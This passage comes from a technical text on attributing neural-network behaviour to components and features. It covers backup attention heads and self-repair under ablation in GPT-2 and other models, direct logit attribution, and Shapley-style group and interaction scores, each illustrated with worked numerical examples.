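So far the parts have mostly been pieces of input, but the same arithmetic applies to the components of a language model. Removing a passage from a prompt leaves the text of the other passages unchanged, whereas removing a component can change what components in later layers do, because they compute their outputs from what the earlier layers produced.

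A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Every head and MLP reads the stream and adds a vector to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and converts it into logits, one number for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

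### Three ways to remove a head

Ablating a component means replacing its output while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on a head's average output. They found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which inserts the head's average output over a set of reference texts. This removes information that varies between the texts, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps information they share, such as the fact that it is a name. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another text.

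These replacements are baselines, and each defines a different v. The choice of reference texts also matters. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, tried the versions of mean ablation that were practical for its benchmarks. Removing either a set of reasoning heads or a set of base-model heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished the two groups.

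With any of the three, the later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream, and the removal effect r(S) includes their responses.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the logit of the right name (Mary) minus the logit of the other name (John). This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

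They first looked for heads that act on the output directly. For each head, they changed only what it sends straight to the output and held all the other heads at their original values. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the difference most (the first number is the layer). These "name movers" attend mostly to the right name and copy it to the output. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, copy names with the opposite sign and so lower the difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads limit the loss from confident mistakes.

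Then they ablated all three name movers at once, using averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

Wang and colleagues measured direct effects again after the ablation and found that heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They chose eight of these, using a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four behave much like the original name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mostly follow John. The negative heads also opposed the right name less, and one of them, 10.7, began to favour it. The recovery therefore came from both added support and reduced opposition.

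Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found a similar result in their own measurements. Removing the three name movers reduced a difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups had 1.9 times the effect of the individual removals added up, so leave-one-out scores would predict only about half of the joint effect. The components are redundant, as passages A and B are, but most of the duplicate work shows up only after the original is removed.

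### Scores that add up for the run that happened

Direct logit attribution gives each component a score without ablating anything. Let c_i be the vector that component i adds to the stream at the last token, u the direction that the model reads as evidence for token y, and σ the scale by which it divides the stream. Then, apart from any constant terms,

logit of y = the sum of (c_i · u)/σ over all components i

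where the initial embedding of the token also counts as a component. The scale σ depends on the whole stream, so the formula is additive only if σ keeps the value it had in the actual run. With σ fixed, the scores sum exactly to the logit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show that each score is the component's direct effect, meaning the change in the logit if its vector vanished from the final sum while every other component kept its recorded output.

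Direct logit attribution thus satisfies the all-subsets condition, but for a v in which removing a component never changes the others' outputs. Ablation uses a different v because it lets those outputs change.

Each score is also a marginal contribution in the real model. Suppose we start with every component zeroed and switch them on from the first layer to the last, with σ fixed. When a component is switched on, all earlier ones are already on, so it produces the same vector as in the full run. All later ones are still off, so its marginal contribution is exactly its direct effect. Direct logit attribution uses this one order, while the Shapley value averages over all orders. Direct logit attribution correctly predicts the effect of removing every component after a given layer, but not the effect of removing an early component when later ones stay.

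Two heads are enough to show the difference. Head H adds 10 to the logit of the right answer. Head K, in a later layer, adds 7 when H's output is missing and nothing otherwise. For comparison, the last column replaces K with an eraser, which subtracts 7 when H's output is present and nothing otherwise. No other component affects the logit.

| | K is a backup | K is an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of H and K | 10 and 0 | 10 and −7 |
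| Logit in the intact model | 10 | 3 |
| Drop from removing H | 3 | 3 |
| Drop from removing K | 0 | −7 |
| Sum of the two single drops | 3 | −4 |
| Drop from removing both | 10 | 3 |

In both columns, the direct effects add up to the drop from removing both heads, but they overstate the drop from removing H alone by 7. The single-ablation scores match the drop from removing each head alone, but their sum is 7 less than the drop from removing both. The interaction term between H and K is −7 in both columns.

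H has a direct effect of 10 and an ablation effect of 3 in both columns. Examining H alone therefore cannot show whether a backup or an eraser is responsible for the difference, but ablating K as well can.

The eraser, K, could be purely linear and output −0.7 times whatever H adds. Although a linear model is additive in its inputs, the effects of its components need not add up when one component feeds into another. Here, K contributes nothing if H is removed.

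### How much of the lost effect returns

McGrath and colleagues compared direct effects with ablation effects in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a known fact, such as a player's sport, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect, which is surprising because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

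In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of that compensation came from the MLPs lowering the logit less. McGrath and colleagues named the increased contribution of other attention layers the Hydra effect.

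Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether this also happens with single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The self-repair for H in the table is 7.

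They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the test on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to how much ablation harmed the prediction.

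Part of the repair happens without any other component changing its output. Removing a head usually shortens the vector in the residual stream. The model then divides by a smaller σ, which amplifies everything that remains, including the other evidence for the right token. For one head in Pythia-160M, σ shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe this as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they treat the figure as rough. They calculated it by clipping each token's share to between 0 and 100%, which can raise the average when the shares are noisy.

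Erasers account for another part of the repair, and a few neurons are often responsible for much of it. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons repair a head depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

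None of this explains why training produces backups. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause might be dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda propose that many heads can do the same task, and that each acts only if the stream still signals that the task needs doing. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which supports the proposal. However, some basic types of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

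In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea that compensating components switch on when another is removed. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry about half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this signal from normal, through neutral, to the value for the opposite verdict, rather than deleting it. Of 81 downstream units, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-copying heads they could test also changed roughly in proportion to the signal, all in the opposite direction.

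A proportional response is evidence against a switch that flips when the signal fails. But Ahmad and colleagues call any unit with a negative slope a "counterweight", and a backup can also have a negative slope. If K's output is 0.7 times the amount by which H falls short of 10, K outputs zero in the intact model and has the same slope as the eraser. So the slope alone does not show that the seven heads were suppressing the answer before the ablation.

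Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's findings, because swapping a signal for its opposite does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting it does.

### One score per component from random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use least squares to score components. Their method, COAR, sets a random few per cent of the components to zero and records the output, repeats this many thousands of times, then fits one additive score per component. They acknowledge that networks are not additive and test experimentally whether the scores still predict well.

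The components are much smaller than heads. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they are 22,720 filters. When 5% of the filters were removed, COAR's predictions correlated with the true outputs at 0.65, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out. That gap is plausible because each test removes more than a thousand filters at once, while leave-one-out scores come from removing one filter at a time.

In GPT-2, the components are 64,512 weight vectors. Shah and colleagues fitted the scores on short stories using 200,000 ablations, each removing 2.5% of the vectors. On new random sets, the average correlation was 0.89 with 1% of the vectors removed, 0.85 with 2.5% and 0.83 with 5%. For Phi-2, a larger model answering yes-or-no questions, it was 0.66 at both 1% and 2.5%, and 0.58 at 5%.

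The scores also helped choose useful joint removals. Zeroing eight filters in ResNet-50 cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without affecting overall accuracy. Such an edit can work even if the scores mispredict the size of the joint effect, as long as they identify the right filters.

High correlations on random ablations are weak evidence that scores account for backup heads. Removing a random 2.5% of the weight vectors removes a small part of many heads, and almost never a whole head. The problem would remain if the parts being scored were whole heads. If each head were kept with probability 0.975, a given pair would be missing together in only about 125 of 200,000 samples. The best-fitting scores would then be about 3.2 for H and 0.2 for K, and their sum is far below the joint effect of 10.

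### Searching for sets instead of single heads

Wang and colleagues had already recognized that a good explanation must hold when several components are removed together. Their proposed circuit of 26 heads, including the backups, retains 87% of the logit difference when they ablate all other heads. To test whether the circuit was missing anything, they removed the same heads from it and from the full model and compared the results. The discrepancies were small for random sets and whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

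Gong and colleagues use joint ablation to find backups. They measure the effect of ablating each head with the name movers present, measure it again with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. In the two-head example, the effect of a backup K rises from 0 to 7, while an eraser's effect falls to 0. They prove that this change in effect equals the sum of all the interaction terms, of every order, that link the head to the removed set. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on every measurement of that head in the intact model, including its activation, slope and single ablation.

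On GPT-2 small, the ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, against 0.60 for single ablation and 0.67 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 0.40, below chance, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The method's main limitation is that it requires already knowing which heads to remove first.

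Backups and erasers can also operate at the same time. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another. The backup heads responded more and more strongly, while the heads that suppress copying weakened until they suppressed almost nothing. An eraser can compensate only by as much as it was subtracting, unless it starts to contribute positively, as head 10.7 did.

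Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare backups to a puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so removing her throw does not change whether the bottle breaks. Philosophers recover the intuitive answer, that Suzy's throw caused the break, by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. The equivalent for a model is to ablate a head while holding some later components at their original outputs.

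Pinning reverses the ranking in GPT-2 small. Under ordinary ablation, the backups score 0.74 and the name movers 0.14, which also indicates that the backups were not completely dormant. When the scores are averaged over many choices of which components to pin, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Ablation with all later components pinned would measure the direct effect, so this average lies between the ordinary ablation score and the direct effect. For H, pinning the backup half the time gives (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5.

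Their search method, JuntaLearner, scores whole sets of heads in this way and gradually shrinks the sets. On five tasks in three models, removing the heads it chose disrupted the target task more, relative to other tasks, than removing those chosen by gradient-based attribution. However, it outputs a ranking, which does not show how large the effect of removing several heads together will be.

Attribution graphs map how a model's internal parts influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite work on these graphs by Ameisen and colleagues (2025) among methods that use gradients to estimate effects in large models with little compute. They object that first-order estimates of this kind discard interactions. For example, if K is inactive on a prompt, multiplying its output by a slope gives zero, whatever K would do without H.

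Interactions do not always make the effect of joint removal larger than the sum of the single effects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of heads involved in sycophancy, ablated the ten most important heads together. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum for one kind of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. These ratios depend on the measure, which was the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so two heads that shift the logits equally in the same direction would have a joint effect of about twice the sum even if they did not interact. A ratio near 1 therefore does not show that the heads' effects on the logits add up.

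A circuit's measured effect also depends on whether the test removes or restores it. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared removing a circuit from a normal run with restoring it in a corrupted one, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The two effects differed by 0.22 to 0.85 across all five test cases, whereas they would be equal in an additive model with the same baseline. Joint ablations of attention and MLP components also showed clear interactions.

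### Is self-repair a measurement problem?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant or important when other components perfectly compensate for its removal. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether credit should go to the layer that acted in the intact model or to the layers that would have replaced it.

Self-repair makes it harder to find out how GPT-2 small produced "Mary". The name movers copied the name, yet ablation ranks them below heads that did much less. An automated search that discards components with small ablation effects could therefore discard the name movers. Rushing and Nanda consider this risk moderate on ordinary text, because repair is partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. But they warn that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, and that uneven repair can put borderline components on the wrong side of the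 cutoff.

The 5% drop is the right measure for someone who wants to know what the model can do without those heads. An engineer deleting heads to save computation would want the measurement to include the later layers' response, since it will also occur in the finished product. Someone trying to disable a behaviour also needs to know that removing the name movers will fail. On this view, the ablation measured a real property of the model, and the mistake is to read the result as the heads' share of the original output or to add it to the results of other single ablations.

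The second reading is only as reliable as the ablation. Rushing and Nanda point out that replacing a head's output can put the model into a state that no text would produce. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, zeroing a head that supports the right token can raise that token's logit, purely because the normalisation scale changes. The increase is real in the altered network, but it may be a poor guide to how the model behaves on any real input. They recommend either holding the normalisation scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which removes this artefact but still lets the backups respond.

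## Products of many features and scores for groups

Even when no list of scores matches every removal effect, some lists come closer than others. You et al. asked how close the best list can come for two simple functions, and the answer led them to score groups of features instead of single features.

### The smallest total error

As before, the deletion error of a set S is |r(S) − a(S)| and its insertion error is |v(S) − a(S)|. You and colleagues add up one of these errors over all subsets and look for the scores with the lowest total. For deletion, this is a linear program:

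minimise the sum of β(S) over all subsets S, subject to β(S) ≥ r(S) − a(S) and β(S) ≥ a(S) − r(S)

The unknowns are the n scores and one number β(S) per subset, which equals that subset's error at the solution.

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose solutions bound the optimal value of the first. Here a dual solution gives each subset S a weight y(S) between −1 and 1, such that the weights of the subsets containing any given part sum to zero. Each error |r(S) − a(S)| is at least y(S) · (r(S) − a(S)), and the scores cancel when we sum over all subsets, so the total error of any list of scores is at least the sum of y(S) · r(S).

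In the three-passage example, we can give weight 1 to the sets C, AB and ABC, and weight −1 to A, B, AC and BC. Each passage is in two sets with weight 1 and two with weight −1, so the weights are valid. The bound is 12 + 18 + 18 − 0 − 0 − 12 − 12 = 24, so no scores have a total deletion error below 24.

The leave-one-out scores (0, 0, 12) and the Shapley values (5, 5, 8) both reach this minimum, so the criterion does not distinguish between them. The scores (6, 6, 6), which rank the passages equally, and (6, 0, 12), which treat the interchangeable passages A and B differently, also reach it. Insertion error is more selective here because the Shapley values reach its minimum, which is also 24, but the leave-one-out scores do not.

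### One product of d features

The first function that You and colleagues studied is the product of d features that are each 0 or 1. With all features at 1 and a baseline of 0, this is a large AND, and removing any non-empty set lowers the output from 1 to 0. They proved that every dual solution gives a lower bound on the total deletion error, but they did not derive a formula for the best bound. Instead, they solved the program numerically for d from 2 to 20 and fitted a curve to the results:

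−1.030 + e^(−1.171 + 0.665d)

They conjecture that the minimum keeps growing exponentially in this way. On this curve, the exponential part grows 1.94-fold with each added feature.

For even d, one can find the exact minimum by hand. The following calculation is not from the paper. Give weight 1 to every non-empty set of at most d/2 features and weight −1 to every larger set. Each feature is in equally many sets of both kinds, so the weights are valid. Every removal effect is 1, so the bound is the number of smaller sets minus the number of larger ones:

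C(d, d/2) − 1

Giving every feature a score of 2/d reaches this bound. These scores underestimate the effect of removing fewer than half the features, are exact when half are removed, and overestimate the effect of removing more. With four features, for example, each score is 1/2 and the total error is 5.

These scores sum to 2, although the model's output is 1. Other lists reach the same minimum, but all of them sum to at least 2d/(d + 2), which is more than 1 when d is greater than 2. With four or more features, requiring completeness therefore always reduces accuracy by this measure. The table shows by how much for ten features.

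| Score of each of 10 features | Sum of scores | Total deletion error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (leave-one-out) | 10 | 4,097 |
| 0.1 (Shapley) | 1 | 511 |
| 0.2 (lowest error) | 2 | 251 |

The formula confirms that the total grows exponentially. At d = 20 it gives 184,755, and the fitted curve is within 0.3% of that. For large d, the minimum is close to 2^d · √(2/(πd)), so it nearly doubles with each added feature, slightly faster than the fitted rate.

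However, the number of subsets also doubles with each added feature, so the total error grows mostly because there are more removals. The average error per non-empty subset falls from 0.33 with two features to 0.25 with ten and 0.18 with twenty, and it would be about 0.08 with a hundred. An average of 0.18 is still substantial when every true effect is 1, and some errors are much larger. When d is 20, the error for removing a single feature is 0.9.

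You et al. also repeated the analysis with squared errors and found similar growth. The minimum total squared error is exactly 2^d/(d + 1) − 1, reached when each feature scores 2/(d + 1), so the average squared error also falls.

The deletion result depends on the explanation having no constant term. If it could include a constant drop of 1 for any removal, scores of zero would match every non-empty removal. Scores of zero also make insertion easy for a single product, because they are right for every set except the full one. You et al. use this to prove that the product's minimum total insertion error is at most 1.

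### Two overlapping products

To get a large insertion error, You and colleagues add a second product. They divide the features into three equal groups, multiply the features in the first two groups, multiply those in the last two, and add the results. The middle group is part of both products. Again they proved that dual solutions give lower bounds and fitted a curve for d up to 20:

4.778 + e^(1.332 + 0.198d)

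Here the exponential part grows by a factor of only 1.22 with each added feature, while the number of subsets doubles, so the average error falls much faster than it does for deletion.

This minimum also has an exact formula when each group has at least two features, again by a calculation that is not in the paper. Give weight 1 to every set that contains a complete product. One can split each of these sets into two smaller sets that both lack some of the shared features, without using any smaller set twice. The smaller sets get weight −1 and all other sets get 0. The weights for each feature then cancel, and the smaller sets all have v = 0. The lower bound is therefore the sum of v over all subsets, which is

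2^(d/3 + 1)

Setting every feature's score to zero reaches this minimum. With 18 features, the total error is 128 across 262,143 non-empty subsets, an average of 0.0005. The best explanation by this criterion therefore assigns no importance to any feature, even though the output is 2 with all the features present and 0 without them. Nearly all the subsets lack part of both products, so they have the most influence on which scores minimize the total.

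The fitted curve is less accurate here. It gives 17 at d = 6, where the exact minimum is 8, and 139 at d = 18, where the exact minimum is 128. One reason may be that most values of d from 2 to 20 do not divide into three equal groups. The exact minimum grows by a factor of 1.26 per feature.

You et al. conclude that explanations with one score per feature fail even on very simple functions, and they blame correlated features. Their functions are simple to write down, but the errors come from the multiplication, and the calculation does not use correlation in the data. A large total error over all subsets also does not show that the scores mislead about the removals a user cares about, although the single-feature errors do show this for the product.

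### One score per term

An explanation can score groups of features, and the groups can overlap. Weiqiu You and colleagues count a group's score towards an insertion only if the inserted set contains the whole group, and towards a deletion if the deleted set contains any member of the group. A single group containing all d features, with a score of 1, then matches every insertion and deletion for the single product. Two overlapping groups, each with a score of 1, do the same for the two products.

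The general theorem covers any polynomial with a baseline of zero. If its terms involve m different sets of features, m groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. The proof adds one set of features at a time. A term disappears when any of its features is zero, and the rules treat the corresponding group the same way.

These group scores are the interaction terms from the first section, so some list of groups can match any v exactly, but the list may be long. The three-passage example needs six groups, because six of its seven interaction terms are non-zero, and a reader might as well look at the seven removal effects. A product of ten features needs only one group, but if any one of ten copies of a fact is enough, all 1,023 non-empty groups need a score, alternating between plus and minus the full effect.

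### Learning the groups

You et al. use this theorem to motivate Sum-of-Parts, a method that turns a trained model into one whose output is a sum over groups. An attention module first selects several groups, each containing 20% of the image patches or words. The original model, its weights frozen, then makes a separate prediction from each group with everything else blanked out. Another attention module gives each group a weight, often zero, and the final output is the weighted sum of the predictions.

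Training uses only the correct answers, with no labels for the groups. Selecting the top 20% of features is an all-or-nothing step, which blocks the gradients that training needs. During training, the model therefore multiplies each group's prediction by the difference between the attention on its selected features and the attention on the rest. If a group's prediction helps, training strengthens the attention on that group's features.

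The method was tested on ImageNet-S (photographs with outlined objects), CosmoGrid (simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which a model estimates two cosmological quantities) and MultiRC (questions about short texts). Most of the competing methods take the top 20% of features from a standard attribution method and have the model predict from only those. Lower numbers are better.

| | ImageNet-S, error rate | CosmoGrid, mean squared error | MultiRC, error rate |
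|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.318 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
| Best competing method | 0.306 | 0.028 | 0.366 |

Sum-of-Parts matched or beat every competitor, but it made almost three times as many errors on photographs as the original model. It could also use more of the input than most competitors, because it had up to 20 groups and they had one group of the same size. Five groups worked about as well as 20, but with two groups the error rate on photographs was 6 percentage points higher than with five, which would put Sum-of-Parts behind the best competitor.

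The learned groups often matched recognisable objects or structures. On photographs, their overlap with the outlined objects was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the next best method. On the maps, many groups corresponded to voids (regions with little matter) or dense clusters. The group scores showed how much each kind of structure contributed to the model's estimate of the universe's matter density, which is hard to tell from scores for single pixels. When the model used voids, they contributed 50.7% on average, compared with 34.0% for clusters.

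Sum-of-Parts has perfect "fidelity", meaning that the contributions add up to the model's output. This form of completeness holds automatically because the model computes its output as a sum. You et al. also measured how quickly predictions recover as features are added back (insertion) and how quickly they fail as features are removed (deletion). On photographs, Sum-of-Parts had the best results on both tests. On MultiRC, it had the best insertion result but the worst deletion result of all the methods.

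They attribute the weak deletion results to groups that compensate for each other. If an image contains several flowers and the model averages over all of them, deleting one flower barely lowers the output. They argue that models that depend on a few features do better on the deletion test, whether or not their explanations are accurate. That is a fair objection to using the test to compare different models, but it also means that scoring groups instead of single features does not remove redundancy.

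None of these tests measures the errors that the theorem describes. The theorem assumes that a group contributes nothing once any member is missing, but an image classifier can often recognise a dog with one patch covered. Sum-of-Parts can also use different groups and weights for the altered image, so deleting a group may not lower the output by that group's contribution.

You and colleagues also checked whether the object could be identified from the shapes of the groups alone, because the weights would then explain little. A convolutional network given only the groups identified the object correctly 0.10% of the time, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. A simpler linear model reached 2.62%, so the shapes carry some information. When human raters tried to guess the model's prediction from the groups, the differences between most methods were too small to show which was best.

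### What happens to single features

Scores for overlapping groups do not give each feature its own score. In the two-product example, a shared feature belongs to two groups that each score 1, so its removal effect is 2, but adding up such effects for several features would count the same groups repeatedly. Splitting each group's score equally among its members would give the Shapley values again, along with their errors. You et al. faced a similar problem in their tests, because a group score does not indicate the order in which to insert the group's pixels, so they grew or shrank all the groups at once.

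Scores for groups that do not overlap are easier to interpret. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) puts interacting features in the same group until no interactions remain between groups. Each group's score is v(group), the value of that group on its own, which is also its Shapley value when the groups are the players. The number of interaction tests grows roughly as n log n. For the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ from the section on Shapley values, the method gives {x₁} a score of 1 and {x₂, x₃} a score of 2, so the scores predict the effect of removing any combination of whole groups.

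The weakness of scoring groups is that interactions can link all the features. The two overlapping products share features, so all d features end up in one group. The three passages also form one group, so a reader learns only their total score, 18.

### Merging parts changes their credit

Analysts can instead choose the groups themselves. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each group as one player and compute Shapley values for the groups. Using 5 groups instead of 50 features reduces the number of terms in the sum for each score by a factor of over 10^13. In one application, they sorted 23 features of car-insurance customers into groups for personal information, driving record and car. For a father with ten penalty points and a recently revoked licence, the driving record clearly raised the predicted probability of a claim.

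They proved that a group's score equals the sum of its members' Shapley values if the model is additive across groups and the groups are statistically independent. Otherwise, the two can differ. In the three-passage example, merging any two passages into one part changes the scores:

| Parts | Scores | Sum of the merged passages' separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5, 5, 8 | |
| A and B merged, C | 12, 6 | 10 |
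| A and C merged, B | 15, 3 | 13 |
| B and C merged, A | 15, 3 | 13 |

A and B together get 10 points when scored separately and 12 when scored as one part, although the model and its input are unchanged. If owners were paid one euro per point, the owners of A and B could gain 2 euros at the expense of C's owner by registering their passages as one.

The change occurs because Shapley values split each interaction term equally among the parts it involves. When A, B and C are separate, A and B together get two thirds of the three-way term of −12, which is −8. After the merger, that term involves only two parts, so the merged part gets half of it, −6. All the other terms give A and B the same total as before. A merger can therefore change a group's credit only through terms that contain at least two of its members and at least one part outside it.

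This explains why, in Jullum and colleagues' simulations with independent features, adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model did not make the two ways of scoring groups differ. Each product contains at most one feature from any group. They reported large differences for a nonlinear model with independent features, but that model also had only pairwise interactions, so the exact scores should agree. The differences may come from random error in their estimates, which averaged 1,000 samples.

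Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) point out in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that the Banzhaf value has the same problem except when a merger involves exactly two parts. A and B have Banzhaf scores of 6 each, and the merged part gets 12. But the merger also lowers C's score from 9 to 6, even though passage C was not merged.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the conflict to interactions that involve some but not all members of a group. This is true for the group score they propose, which leaves out such interactions, but not for the Shapley value of a merged part. There, the change from 10 to 12 comes entirely from the three-way term, which contains both A and B.

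Zheng and colleagues' score gives a group its proportional share of every interaction that contains all its members. With only the AND terms in the first section's table, A and B together would get −14 (−6 from their own term and −8 from the three-way term), even though adding them never lowers v. But the method also allows OR patterns, which switch on when any member is present. The same v can then be written as 12 for C, 18 for "A or B" and −12 for "A, B or C", which gives A and B a score of 10. The method searches for the description with the least total interaction strength, which favours this one over the AND terms (42 against 54). The score still depends on the description as well as on the model's outputs.

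The same idea may be more useful for judging whether a proposed group is a natural unit. Zheng and colleagues measure what share of the interaction strength involving a group comes from interactions that contain every member of the group. In networks trained on functions with known interactions, the share averaged 0.95 for groups that always acted together and 0.01 for groups that never did. In a BERT model that classifies film reviews, it was 0.74 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which splits the film title "Blair Witch". This ordering is sensible, but the two phrases were hand-picked.

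Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, reject the idea that group scores should be sums. In their example, a computer system fails only if both of its components fail. When both are healthy, either one fully explains why the system works, so each gets a score of 1, and so does the pair. Their method then searches for the smallest sets that fully explain an outcome. With v as the measure, the same search would return two sets for the three passages, A with C and B with C. These show that the answer needs the exchange rate and one copy of the revenue figure, but the search becomes slow when the smallest sufficient set is large, because it tries all sets in order of size.

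## Adding scores for interactions between features

The full list of interaction terms, including those for single features, matches every removal effect. To predict the effect of removing a set of features, a user adds up every term that includes at least one of them.

In the three-passage example, the scores exactly predict the effects of removing A alone and of removing A and B together. Removing A eliminates the terms for A, AB, AC and ABC, which sum to 6 − 6 + 12 − 12 = 0. Removing A and B eliminates every term except C's own, and the eliminated terms sum to 6 + 6 − 6 + 12 + 12 − 12 = 18.

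If a score counts only when all the members of its set are present, only the interaction terms reproduce v on every subset. This follows from Gevaert and Saeys's observation that the formula that turns v into interaction terms and the one that turns the terms back into v imply each other. There can be up to 2^n − 1 terms, as many as there are removal effects, so they save space only if most of them are zero or small enough to ignore.

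### Cutting off the larger terms

In practice, an explanation scores only sets of up to k features, where k is called its order. For 100 passages, order 2 requires 5,050 scores and order 3 requires 166,750. Because the interaction terms are the only scores that match every removal effect, an explanation of order k can do so only if all terms with more than k members are zero. At order 1, this is the all-subsets condition. Adding scores for pairs relaxes the condition, but the explanation still can't match every removal effect if any term with three or more members is nonzero.

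If we keep the example's single and pairwise terms and drop the three-way term of −12, the predictions of v are right for every single passage and every pair, but the prediction for all three passages is 30 instead of 18. The three-way term disappears when any passage is removed, so leaving it out makes all seven predicted removal effects 12 too high. Researchers have therefore proposed rules that spread the terms for larger sets over the sets that do get scores, so that the total is correct.

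Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, leave every term below order k alone and put the whole remainder on the sets of exactly k parts:

score of S = m(S) if |S| < k

score of S = the sum of m(T)/C(|T|, k) over all T that contain S, if |S| = k

The Shapley-Taylor index adds the parts in a random order and assigns each term with more than k members to the last k of them to arrive. Every group of k members is equally likely to be last, so on average the term is split equally among these groups. At order 1 (k = 1), this gives the Shapley value. The "Taylor" in the name refers to the Taylor series, which describes a function by its derivatives at one point (here the empty input) and collects what is left in a remainder.

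In the example, order 2 leaves the single scores at 6, 6 and 0 and adds a third of −12 to each pair's score, giving −10 for AB, 8 for AC and 8 for BC. The total is still 18, but the prediction for A and B together is 6 + 6 − 10 = 2, while the actual value of v is 6.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, instead choose the scores by regression. They minimise the squared error in predicting v over all subsets, with the same weights that produce Shapley values and the same requirement that the total be exact. They proved that no other weighted fit of this kind satisfies completeness and the interaction versions of linearity, symmetry and the null-player condition. The solution is

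score of S = m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) · |S|/(k + |S|) · C(k, |S|) · R(S)

where R(S) is the sum of m(T) · C(|T| − 1, k)/C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) over all T that contain S and have more than k members. The remainder therefore affects scores of every size. At order 2, each pair in the example takes half of the −12 and each single passage takes −1/6 of it, which raises the single scores by 2.

| Set | v(S) | Shapley-Taylor score | Predicted v(S) | Faith-Shap score | Predicted v(S) |
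|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B | 6 | −10 | 2 | −12 | 4 |
| A, C | 18 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| B, C | 18 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| A, B, C | 18 | none | 18 | none | 18 |

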